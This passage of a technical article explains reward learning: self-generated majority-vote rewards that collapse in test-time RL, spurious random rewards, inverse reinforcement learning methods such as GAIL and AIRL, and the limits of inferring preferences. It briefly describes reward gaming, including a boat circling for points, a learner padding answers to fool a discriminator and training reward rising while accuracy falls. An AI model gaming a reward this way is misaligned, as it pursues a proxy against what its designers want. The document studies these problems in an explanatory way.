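He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for longer, on about 17,000 problems from DAPO's collection. At first, majority voting matched or beat training on the true answers on three competition benchmarks, but then scores fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. The researchers tuned four settings for each of five self-made rewards, and nearly every combination eventually got worse. Voting and self-certainty lasted longest. With the most stable settings, performance collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

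Gupta and Joshi report that in one of the team's majority-vote runs, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in roughly 260 steps. Other groups have seen the same pattern. In one case from the survey, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose.

Average scores can hide the early damage. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied how a wrong consensus displaces right answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the models in that study lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it on only 0.7%, while average single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose. This can happen if the models become more reliable on problems they already solved fairly often.

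The size of the training set explains much of the apparent contradiction between these collapses and the results from test-time training. He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of different sizes. It stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Training on 32 problems moved the model's output probabilities about half as far from the original as training on 512 did. The researchers suggest that the model memorises a few answers without changing how it reasons in general. Scores on AIME 2024 and AMC improved even when they chose 32 problems on which the model's initial majority answer was nearly always wrong.

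AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. MATH-500 is close in size to the set of 512 problems on which training collapsed, but Zuo and colleagues went through it only 10 times, compared with about 37 times for the set of 512. Their good results therefore don't show that voting would stay stable in longer training on a large collection.

How soon a model collapses also depends on what it knew beforehand. He et al. measured when the share of correct rewards fell below 1% in seven models. The models that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. A short training run with majority voting can therefore help a developer choose a base model. It needs no answer key and uses less than a fifth of the computation of the full training runs.

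### When random rewards also work

A rising test score is weaker evidence for a self-made reward than it seems. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on several rewards, some of them deliberately useless, and measured the change on MATH-500:

| Reward for | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The majority answer | 27.1 |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
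| Nothing in particular (random) | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Most of this model's gain did not depend on whether the rewarded answers were right. But Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse with random rewards. The Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

Random rewards should cancel out, because every answer has an average advantage of 0. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to a part of GRPO called clipping, which stops an update from pushing a token's probability much further once it has changed by a set proportion. With a limit of 20%, a token that starts at 0.02 stops receiving upward pushes at 0.024, while one that starts at 0.9 never reaches its limit of 1.08, because a probability can't exceed 1. Over many updates, this favours behaviours that are already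 common. One such behaviour in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing code as it reasons, which tends to go with correct answers. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of answers with code rose from about 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards.

Another explanation is that the model had seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the remaining text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a fresh benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The study also found that a standard chat format sharply lowered the Qwen model's score, and that training mostly restored it to its level without the format.

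Such a low baseline makes any training look good. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by Shao's group, describes a meaningless prompt that raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a model given a few worked examples in its prompt.

Neither explanation accounts for all the results. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that the clipping effect was too small to carry a learning signal, and that some models outside the Qwen family also improved. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the questions with random tokens. An OLMo-2 model trained on these with random rewards still improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on held-out problems, provided that each string of tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. Memorised questions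 can't explain that result, and the paper suggests instead that random updates can strengthen any useful behaviour the prompt already brings out in the model.

Much of the 36.7-point gain that Zuo and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 may have little to do with voting, because the same model gained 21.4 points on that benchmark from random rewards. Their 15.1-point gain for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is better evidence that voting helps, because random rewards did little for Llama models. Such evidence is scarce because, of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family.

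### Bringing in an outside check

Some remedies improve the vote itself. Mehrish and Vascon weigh answers by whether they agree, how similar their reasoning is and how confident the model was. Their method raised the average gain from 20.4 to 21.7 points and matched plain voting in 54–70% fewer steps. Wang and colleagues update the model more cautiously when the vote is close, and their method matched or beat the strongest alternative in 24 of 30 tests. Both methods still reward a wrong answer when a confident majority gives it.

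Checks from outside the model can catch one. Gupta and Joshi describe three:

- One method accepts the majority answer only if the proof checker Lean verifies a proof of it. Three models trained this way did about as well as with the true answers. One of them averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56.
- Another buys correct answers for 20% of the problems. This prevented collapse when the program chose which problems to label, but not when it picked them at random.
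- A third gives more weight to votes that a tool-based checker supports. It beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, although only 25–39% of the answers the checker approved were right. Discarding every answer that the checker rejected made results worse.

Methods that stabilise training without any outside signal only delayed the collapse.

The outside check also matters for the specification problem. Bootstrapped shaping and learned rankings take all their information from the sparse reward. If that reward were the CoastRunners score, the ranking method would rank circling above finishing and then learn a dense reward for circling. A vote draws on what the model learned from human text, which includes much about what people consider correct. But if a model repeats a popular medical myth in 60% of its answers, voting will train it to repeat the myth more often. Bought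 labels can correct this because they add information about the answers people want that was missing from the model. A Lean proof has a narrower use because it confirms that a formal statement is true, but not that the statement matches the question someone asked.

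## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Demonstrations are another source of outside information about what people want. Someone who does a task well may still be unable to write a reward for it. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives driving as an example. A driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they doubted that they could write down how much weight to give each factor. It is easier to drive for a few minutes and have a program work out the weights.

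### Which rewards explain the behaviour?

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the problem its standard form. Given a policy, and full knowledge of how actions change the state, find the rewards under which that policy is optimal. The policy passes the test if, in every state, the action it takes leads somewhere at least as valuable as any other action would. For a reward that depends only on the state, the condition is

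(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every action a.

R is the list of rewards, one for each state. P_π is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to every other under the demonstrated policy, P_a is the same table for an agent that always takes action a, and I is the identity matrix. A state's value is its own reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, so V = R + γP_πV. Solving for V gives (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, which appears in the formula, so the condition reduces to P_πV ≥ P_aV.

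If every reward is 0, the left side is 0 and the condition holds for any policy. Choi and Kim (2011) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* that infinitely many other rewards also satisfy it. Suppose a demonstrator in the corridor always walks to the end. A reward of 1 at the end explains this, but so does a reward of 1 at position 7 and 0 everywhere else, because after position 7 every action is equally good.

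Ng and Russell therefore added two preferences. The first is for rewards that separate the demonstrated action clearly from the next best one, and the second is for rewards that are small and mostly zero. The program maximises

Σ [Q(s, demonstrated action) − Q(s, next best action)] − λ Σ |R(s)|,

where both sums run over all states and λ sets the strength of the second preference. A limit on the size of each reward stops the first term from growing forever. The whole problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

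The corridor shows how much depends on λ. Take γ = 1, fix the reward for failing at 0, and let every other reward lie between −1 and 1. A reward at position 12 makes the correct action more valuable at all 12 positions before it, so each unit of reward there adds 12 to the first sum and costs λ. The program rewards a position only if its number is greater than λ:

| λ | Positions with a reward of 1 |
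|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 20 |
| 10.5 | 11 to 20 |
| 19.5 | 20 only |
| 20.5 | none |

At 19.5, the method returns the original sparse reward. At 0.5, it returns a reward for every correct step, and the simple Q-learner learns the walk from this reward after about 20 failures. Just above 20, it returns the useless zero reward. The demonstrations are the same in all four cases.

Choi and Kim preferred to sum the gaps to all the other actions, because the gap to the next best action may be an unreliable guide when several policies are optimal. In the corridor the two versions are identical, since there is only one other action.

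### Matching the demonstrator's averages

People rarely have a complete policy, only recordings of demonstrations, and the task may have far too many states to give each one a separate reward. Abbeel and Ng instead assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s). For a car, one feature might equal 1 when the car is in the right lane, and another might equal 1 during a collision.

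Each policy π then has a list of feature expectations,

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …],

which records how much of each feature the policy accumulates on average. Its expected return is simply w · μ(π). If the learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, their returns differ by at most ε, for any weights whose absolute values add up to 1 or less. The learner can therefore do about as well as the demonstrator without ever finding out the true weights.

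The algorithm goes as follows:

1. Start with a random policy and estimate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If the margin is below ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, train a new policy by reinforcement learning on those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

At the end, a person can pick a policy from the collection, or the program can pick one at random at the start of each episode, with probabilities that bring the averages as close as possible to the demonstrator's.

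Abbeel and Ng tested this in a driving simulator. The car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and could drive in any of three lanes or off the road on either side. Five features described the car's position across the road, and ten described the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them very bad. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and the researchers picked a policy by inspection.

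| Style | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learner | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring all cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

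The last two drivers crashed equally often, but the method gave them very different rewards. For the driver who stayed in the middle lane, the weight on that lane was 0.81 and the weight on collisions was close to zero, which fits someone who hits cars only because they are in the way. Abbeel and Ng warn that their theory guarantees only the behaviour, not the weights. The weights would also be misleading if the driver could not see the other cars. The usual methods assume that the demonstrator knows the full state, so Choi and Kim extended IRL to demonstrators with a limited view.

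Two minutes of driving is far less data than the theory asks for. The proof guarantees success with m demonstrations if

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ),

where k is the number of features and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With 15 features, a 5% chance of failure and an error of a tenth of the largest possible return, that comes to about 19,000 demonstrations. The bound covers the worst case, and the simulator was evidently much kinder. On the other hand, there was no true reward to measure against, so the evidence for the driving styles is the match in averages and the researchers' own judgement of the videos.

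The designer still has to choose the features. Suppose someone races the CoastRunners boat properly, and the features are progress round the course and targets hit. A boat that circles in the lagoon makes no progress, so it can't match the demonstration. If the only feature is the game score, a boat can match the demonstrator's score by circling for a while and then stopping. Abbeel and Ng show that when the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, the shortfall grows in proportion to the largest error in the approximation. That error can be large if the features leave out the main aim of the race.

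### Allowing for an inconsistent demonstrator

Real demonstrators vary. A commuter may take the short route on most days and a longer one on others, and no reward makes both choices strictly best. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the perfect demonstrator with one who tends to do better things more often. If a path ζ has total features f_ζ, and θ is the list of reward weights, its probability is

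P(ζ) = e^(θ · f_ζ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the top line over all possible paths. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises. Among all the distributions that match the demonstrator's average features, this one has the most entropy, so it adds no preference between paths that the features don't call for. (The formula is exact when actions have predictable results. For random outcomes Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation.)

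Suppose a demonstrator has two routes, one of three steps and one of five, and takes the shorter one 80% of the time. The only feature is the number of steps, and each costs c. The ratio of the two probabilities is then

0.8 / 0.2 = e^(−3c) / e^(−5c) = e^(2c),

so c = ln 4 / 2, or about 0.69. At that price every extra step halves a route's probability. The result also yields predictions about routes nobody has demonstrated. If a four-step route opens, the model expects the demonstrator to take the three routes 57%, 29% and 14% of the time, from shortest to longest.

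With many features there is no such shortcut, and the program has to adjust the weights gradually to make the recorded paths as likely as possible. The gradient is

demonstrated average features − expected average features under the current weights.

In the example, the demonstrator averages 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4 steps. At a cost of 0 per step, both routes are equally likely and the model expects 4 steps. The gradient is −0.6, so the program raises the cost. The expected average falls to 3.71 at a cost of 0.3 and reaches 3.4 at 0.69. If the demonstrator always took the shorter route, the cost would rise without limit, because no finite cost reduces the probability of the longer route to zero. A penalty on large weights prevents this.

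Ziebart and colleagues used the method to learn how taxi drivers choose routes. They collected more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks and mapped them onto a road network of over 300,000 segments. The reward had 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. The program learned from a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the other 7,403 from their start and destination alone:

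| Prediction | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin method | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-by-action model, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Most of the gain over the fastest route comes from learning the costs from drivers. The choice of learning method matters less, since the last two rows differ by about one point of shared distance.

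The action-by-action model applies the exponential rule to each turn instead of each whole route, so it can give equally good routes different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two begin with the same turn. The action-by-action model gives those two a probability of 25% each and the third 50%, while maximum entropy gives each route a third.

The order of the demonstrations can also matter if the learner sees each one only once. Troussard, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2020), in *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, taught a learner the Towers of Hanoi puzzle from 81 optimal solutions, one for each starting arrangement. When the learner received the solutions in order of reward, the final distance between its average features and the teacher's was 0.040, compared with 0.052 in random order. A teacher needs to know the true reward to sort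 them this way. A learner that picked demonstrations by how likely they were under its own current reward reached a distance of 0.028, compared with 0.050 when it used the whole set at every step.

### Training a classifier instead

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and maximum-entropy IRL both train or plan a new policy each time the reward changes, so they run reinforcement learning inside a loop. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked what policy this loop produces and whether a program could learn it directly.

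Their answer uses the occupancy measure of a policy, which is how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. If the reward can be any function of state and action, and nothing penalises complicated rewards, then IRL followed by reinforcement learning produces a policy with exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. IRL lowers the reward where the learner goes more often than the demonstrator and raises it where the learner goes less often, until their occupancy measures match. The rewards are the dual variables of this matching problem.

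An exact match is a bad goal when the data are limited. A few recordings leave most states unvisited, and a learner that matched them exactly could never enter those states. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, looks for a close match instead. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) gives the objective as

minimise D_JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) − λH(π),

where ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of the learner and the demonstrator. D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is 0 when they are identical. H(π) is the entropy of the policy, so the second term favours a policy that keeps some randomness.

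To estimate that difference, GAIL trains a classifier called the discriminator. It receives a state and an action and estimates the probability D that they came from the demonstrator. The policy gets more reward for actions with a higher D. GAIL alternates between training the discriminator on the policy's latest behaviour and training the policy with the latest discriminator. The policy and discriminator resemble the pair of networks that Florensa and colleagues used to generate goals. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* identifies the same structure in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, where the weights in step 2 distinguish the demonstrator from every policy so far.

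The discriminator supplies a reward long before the learner first succeeds. Suppose the demonstrator always completes the corridor, the learner still acts at random, and the discriminator sees equal numbers of episodes from each. The best possible discriminator divides the demonstrator's visits by the total. One common form of the reward is ln D − ln(1 − D):

| Correct step from | Learner's visits per episode | D | Reward |
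|---|---|---|---|
| Position 0 | 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Position 1 | 1/4 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Position 4 | 1/32 | 0.97 | 3.47 |

A wrong step, which the demonstrator never takes, has a D near 0 and a large negative reward. After one mistake at a position, the simple Q-learner would get it right from then on. As the learner improves, its visits become as frequent as the demonstrator's. Once it completes every walk, D is 0.5 at every position and the reward is 0.

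Once GAIL's policy matches the demonstrations, its discriminator can no longer tell the two apart, so it is useless as a lasting description of the task. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) give this as the reason GAIL recovers a policy but not a reward. A new agent trained on the final discriminator would in effect have a zero reward, under which every policy is optimal.

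### A reward that outlasts its environment

Ng and Russell called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", in words that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes. Fu and colleagues wanted a reward that could live up to this. Their method, AIRL, builds the reward into the discriminator:

D(s, a, s') = e^f / (e^f + π(a|s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

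Here π(a|s) is the probability that the learner's current policy takes action a in state s. This probability is already known, so the discriminator can improve only by adjusting f. Taking ln D − ln(1 − D) as the reward gives f − ln π(a|s), so the policy trains on f plus a bonus for staying random.

If f could be any function of state and action, it would become the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using* (2025) makes the related point that, in IRL generally, the log of the observed policy is always one solution, and all other solutions differ from it by a potential on the states. Such a reward is correct in the original environment, but it amounts to rewarding the agent for copying the demonstrator.

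Suppose the demonstrator in the corridor presses the correct button 90% of the time, and someone then swaps the two buttons at position 10. The learned reward there is ln 0.9 (−0.11) for the old button and ln 0.1 (−2.30) for the other. An agent that trains on this reward in the changed corridor learns to press the old button, which is now wrong and ends its episode.

AIRL avoids this by letting g depend only on the state. The other two terms of f have the form of potential-based shaping, so h can absorb any part of the learned reward that only guides the agent toward its goal. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward depends only on the state and actions have predictable results, g recovers the true reward plus a constant, and h recovers the value function plus a constant. They also prove that a reward that gives the right policy under every possible set of dynamics must depend only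 on the state. The first result requires a technical condition on how the states connect, and the constant can matter if an agent can end an episode early.

With a reward for reaching the end, an agent in the changed corridor has a reason to press the new button at position 10. But this is the original sparse reward, so an agent that starts from scratch again has to wait a million episodes. The value function from the old corridor can shorten this wait. Its value is 1 at every position for an agent that makes no mistakes. Using it as the potential gives each wrong step a penalty of 1, so the simple Q-learner makes at most one mistake at each position. By the shaping theorem, the old values can't change the best policy even if they are wrong for the new corridor.

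Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states, where it recovered the true reward. They then ran two transfer tests in simulation. In the first, an agent learned a reward in a maze and had to reach the goal after the layout changed. Only AIRL with a state-only reward got there consistently. In the second, a reward was learned from demonstrations of a healthy four-legged "ant" running, and a new ant with two legs disabled trained on that reward and had to find a different gait. With AIRL's state-only reward, it achieved a return of 130.3 on the hidden running reward, while GAIL and the other IRL methods failed to adapt. On imitation tasks where the environment didn't change, AIRL and GAIL did about equally well.

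Later attempts to repeat this had mixed results. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used the same environments and found that rewards from a modified AIRL could retrain a policy without further demonstrations. *f-IRL* (2020) ran AIRL on the disabled ant with 16 demonstrations and could not match the published performance, so it reported the original figure for comparison. The reward learned by its own method did transfer, and the ant learned to crawl forward using the broken legs as supports. The principle has support from more than one method, but AIRL seems hard to train reliably. The demonstrators in the ant tests were programs trained on the true reward, which makes them more consistent than people.

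### When copying is enough

Behaviour cloning needs neither a simulator nor a reward. In the unchanged corridor, one recording of a complete walk contains the correct action for all 20 positions. A table that copies those actions succeeds immediately, so any form of IRL would add unnecessary steps.

Copying gets harder when the learner is a neural network with a small chance of error at each step. If it chooses correctly 95% of the time, it completes only 36% of walks. In most tasks one error also leads to others, as it did with the cloned robot policies. Ho and Ermon say that cloning therefore tends to succeed only with large amounts of data. IRL evaluates whole sequences of actions, so a learner that drifts off course still has an incentive to return.

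Abbeel and Ng compared IRL with three methods of copying the demonstrator on a grid of 128 × 128 squares, divided into 64 regions. About one in ten regions carried a reward, and 30% of moves failed and went in a random direction. One copying method repeated the demonstrator's action in any square that appeared in the recordings and moved at random elsewhere. The other two learned a single rule for each region. IRL approached the demonstrator's performance after a few recordings, while copying square by square needed far more. The two region-based methods did better than square-by-square copying at first but never reached the demonstrator's level, because the best move varies within a region.

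The test favoured IRL in two ways. The features were the same 64 regions the researchers had used to build the true reward, and IRL could plan with perfect knowledge of how moves work, which the copying methods did not use. In general, IRL needs fewer demonstrations than copying, but it requires a good set of features or a flexible network, and either a model of the environment or many trial episodes in it. That is a good trade when demonstrations are hard to collect and simulation is easy to run.

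### Worked answers without a checker

For a language model, a demonstration is a question paired with a good answer. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate such answers, while reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards needs a checker. Many tasks, such as writing proofs in ordinary prose, legal arguments or essays, have plenty of good written examples but no checker. IRL is a natural fit for these tasks.

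The adversarial approach applies to language models with few changes. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token. A discriminator, which can also be a language model, compares an expert's answer with the learner's answer to the same question and estimates which one the expert wrote. The learner's reward is the estimated probability that its own answer is the expert's.

Such a reward can distinguish between answers that a pass-or-fail check would treat alike. Suppose the learner writes 8 wrong answers, and the discriminator gives one a probability of 0.4 and the other seven 0.1. A pass-or-fail check would give GRPO no learning signal. With the discriminator's probabilities as rewards, the update favours the higher-scoring answer exactly as if it were the only correct one of the 8. This helps if that answer scored higher because of its reasoning, but does harm if it scored higher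 because of its tone.

A discriminator starts with whatever difference is easiest to detect. If experts write 400 words and the learner writes 200, the discriminator can separate them by length, and the learner can earn reward by padding. Once the lengths match, a discriminator that keeps training has to find another difference. In principle this continues until the discriminator relies on the quality of the reasoning, but it can only penalise flaws it can recognise. If it can't tell a valid proof from one with a subtle gap, both earn the same reward.

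AIRL's main advantage matters less for text generation, because adding a token always has the same effect on the text, so the dynamics never change as they did for the ant. A state-only reward isn't much of a restriction either, because the state is the text so far, which already includes every earlier action. The judgement of quality still has to transfer from the questions that experts answered to those that nobody has answered.

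## What demonstrations leave undetermined

A reward inferred from demonstrations can fit them exactly and still differ from what the demonstrator wanted. If a demonstrator always walks to the end of the corridor, that behavior is consistent with the goal reward of 1, with a bonus of 0.05 for each correct step, and with a reward of 0 everywhere.

The first two rewards both teach an agent to walk to the end, so in this corridor it hardly matters which one is right. It would matter if the corridor had a shortcut, an extra action at position 5 that leads straight to position 19. With γ = 0.99, the goal reward makes the shortcut worth 0.99 and the remaining 15-step walk worth 0.87, so the agent takes the shortcut. The step bonus makes the shortcut worth 0.10 and the walk 0.70, so the agent goes the long way. We can't tell from the demonstrations which reward is right, because no demonstrator had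 a shortcut available.

### What each kind of demonstrator reveals

How much demonstrations leave undetermined about the reward depends on how the demonstrator chooses actions given that reward. IRL methods usually assume one of three models. An optimal demonstrator takes only the best actions. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes action a with a probability proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)), where Q is the optimal Q-value, so mistakes that lose more expected return are rarer, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. A maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random.

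Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which changes to the reward remain invisible even with unlimited data from a single environment:

| What the program observes | Changes it can't detect |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that sometimes takes each of the best actions | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every state |
| A Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy policy, with the amount of noise known | Potential-based shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while its average stays the same |
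| Noisy comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | Changes to rewards for transitions that can't happen |

The first row leaves the most room. A new reward R' fits if there is any function Ψ of the state for which

E[R'(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the best actions and no others. Ψ is the value function under the new reward, and it can be anything. This row does exclude the zero reward, because a demonstrator with nothing to gain would sometimes make the wrong move.

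A noisy demonstrator reveals more than a perfect one, because the pattern of mistakes shows how much each choice matters. In the original corridor with β = 3 and γ = 1, a demonstrator with the goal reward is right 95% of the time at every position. With the step bonus, accuracy falls from 95% at the entrance to 54% at position 19, where only 0.05 of reward is still at stake. A long enough record of choices is therefore enough to distinguish these two rewards. But the potential-shaped version of the goal reward also gives 95% at every position, so it can't be distinguished from the original this way.

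The size of the reward can be inferred from demonstrations only if β is known, because doubling either the goal reward or β raises accuracy to 99.8%.

For the maximum-causal-entropy model, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for every reward that fits:

f(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s'|s, a) v(s') + v(s)

Here π is the observed policy, λ is the weight on randomness, T gives the probability of each next state s', and the sum runs over those states. The function v is arbitrary, and each choice of v produces exactly one reward, under which v is the value function. With n states and k actions there are nk unknown rewards, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, so n numbers remain free. The corridor has 40 rewards and 20 independent probabilities, which leaves 20 free numbers.

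Suppose a demonstrator is right 90% of the time at each position, with λ = 1 and γ = 1. Setting v to 0 gives a reward for copying the demonstrator, which AIRL was designed to avoid. Setting v to 2.30 at every position gives 2.20 for finishing, −0.11 for each earlier right step and 0 for failing. These values look like the reward of someone who wants to finish and dislikes each step along the way.

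Recent theory has extended these results without removing the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for continuous states and actions. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the formula to tasks with a time limit and uses assumptions about sparsity and rank to choose among the rewards that fit.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* that for some tasks, no reward based only on the current state, action and next state will work. They also drew random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the tasks had no such reward. For example, a person crossing a grid may want to keep moving in one direction, either left or right. A reward that makes always going left and always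 going right both optimal also makes alternating between them optimal, because both moves are then best at every square. Adding the chosen direction to the state would solve this problem, but someone would first have to notice that it was missing.

### Moving to a new environment

If the agent stays in the environment where the demonstrations were given, most of this ambiguity is harmless, because the rewards that fit the demonstrations have the same best policies. Cao and colleagues point out that economists have long faced the harder case, in which the environment changes. To predict how people will respond to a change in regulation, an economist needs to know their actual preferences, not just any preferences that fit their past behaviour.

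Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged even when the dynamics change, provided that the program computes it from the state the agent actually reaches. Moving reward between outcomes while keeping the same average can change the optimal policy under new dynamics. Suppose a button opens door A half the time and door B half the time, and the demonstrations imply that pressing it is worth 1 on average. The true reward could be 1 for each door, 2 for A and 0 for B, or −98 for A and 100 for B. If the button always opens A in the new environment, pressing it is worth 1, 2 or −98, respectively.

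Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly can give an action any expected value. The proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state. AIRL's state-only reward avoids the problem, but it assumes that the true reward also depends only on the state.

Demonstrations from a second environment can rule out some of the remaining rewards. For example, someone who takes the shortcut in the altered corridor rules out the step bonus. Cao and colleagues prove that two maximum-causal-entropy demonstrators with the same reward determine it up to a constant if their discount factors or environments differ sufficiently. A more patient demonstrator responds more strongly to later rewards, so comparing the two separates a step's immediate reward from the value of what follows. In the corridor, demonstrations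 with two known discount factors determine the reward except for a constant added to both actions at the entrance, and that constant can't affect any choice.

The comparison is sensitive to measurement error if the two cases are nearly alike. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the calculation divides by their difference of 0.01, so an error of 0.01 in the measured behaviour can become an error of 1 in the inferred values.

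An agent may not need to identify the reward fully. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review that connects IRL with economics, reports a 2022 proof that sufficiently different environments guarantee that the learned reward transfers, even if it is still partly ambiguous. The choice of environments matters because a driver who never meets a pedestrian reveals nothing about how much weight they give to pedestrians. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a reward taught in one environment can also work in a second, while teaching only in the second leaves ambiguity that causes failures in the first.

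### Telling wants from mistakes

All these results assume that the program knows how the demonstrator chooses. A person might press the right button everywhere except at position 10, where they always press the wrong one. They may want to reach the end but misremember one button. They may want to stop at position 10 and have made no mistakes. Or they may want to fail immediately and be wrong about nearly every button.

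In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy π = p(R). The planner contains all the person's skills and biases. For any reward, some planner produces the observed policy, so behaviour alone can't rule out any account of what the person wants. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, because a planner can be irrational in any of them.

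The obvious response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward. They show that three absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do in each situation, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
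- The person gets −1 for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

In the shortest explanation that fits, applying the planner to the reward generates the person's behaviour. A few more lines of code turn that behaviour into any of the three explanations above, so each is at most a few lines longer than the shortest. Any sensible explanation can also be reversed in a similar way. A person who wants R and plans well behaves identically to a person who wants −R and plans to get as little −R as possible, and describing the second person takes only two extra minus signs.

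Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with supporting examples, that the explanation people would accept is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The theorem depends on the programming language, since a contrived language could make any chosen explanation short. But the reversed explanation needs only the minus signs, so it's hard to see how a general preference for simplicity could exclude it.

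People nevertheless judge each other's aims all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that these assumptions go beyond a preference for simple explanations and do not come from observation. IRL methods would need some of the same assumptions built in.

### Which wrong assumptions do harm

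The standard models are assumptions of this kind, and no person fits any of them exactly. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the model still allow a correct inference with unlimited data:

| Error | What the inferred reward still gets right |
|---|---|
| Wrong β in the Boltzmann model, or wrong weight on randomness in the entropy model | The ranking of all policies |
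| Boltzmann model with the wrong form of noise, but the demonstrator still takes the best actions most often | The best policies |
| Optimal model, but the demonstrator sometimes errs | Nothing guaranteed |
| Wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, in any of the three models | Nothing guaranteed |

The second row covers a lot of inconsistent behaviour, but not a person who always errs at position 10. That person's most frequent action there is the wrong one, so the Boltzmann model infers that they prefer to stop.

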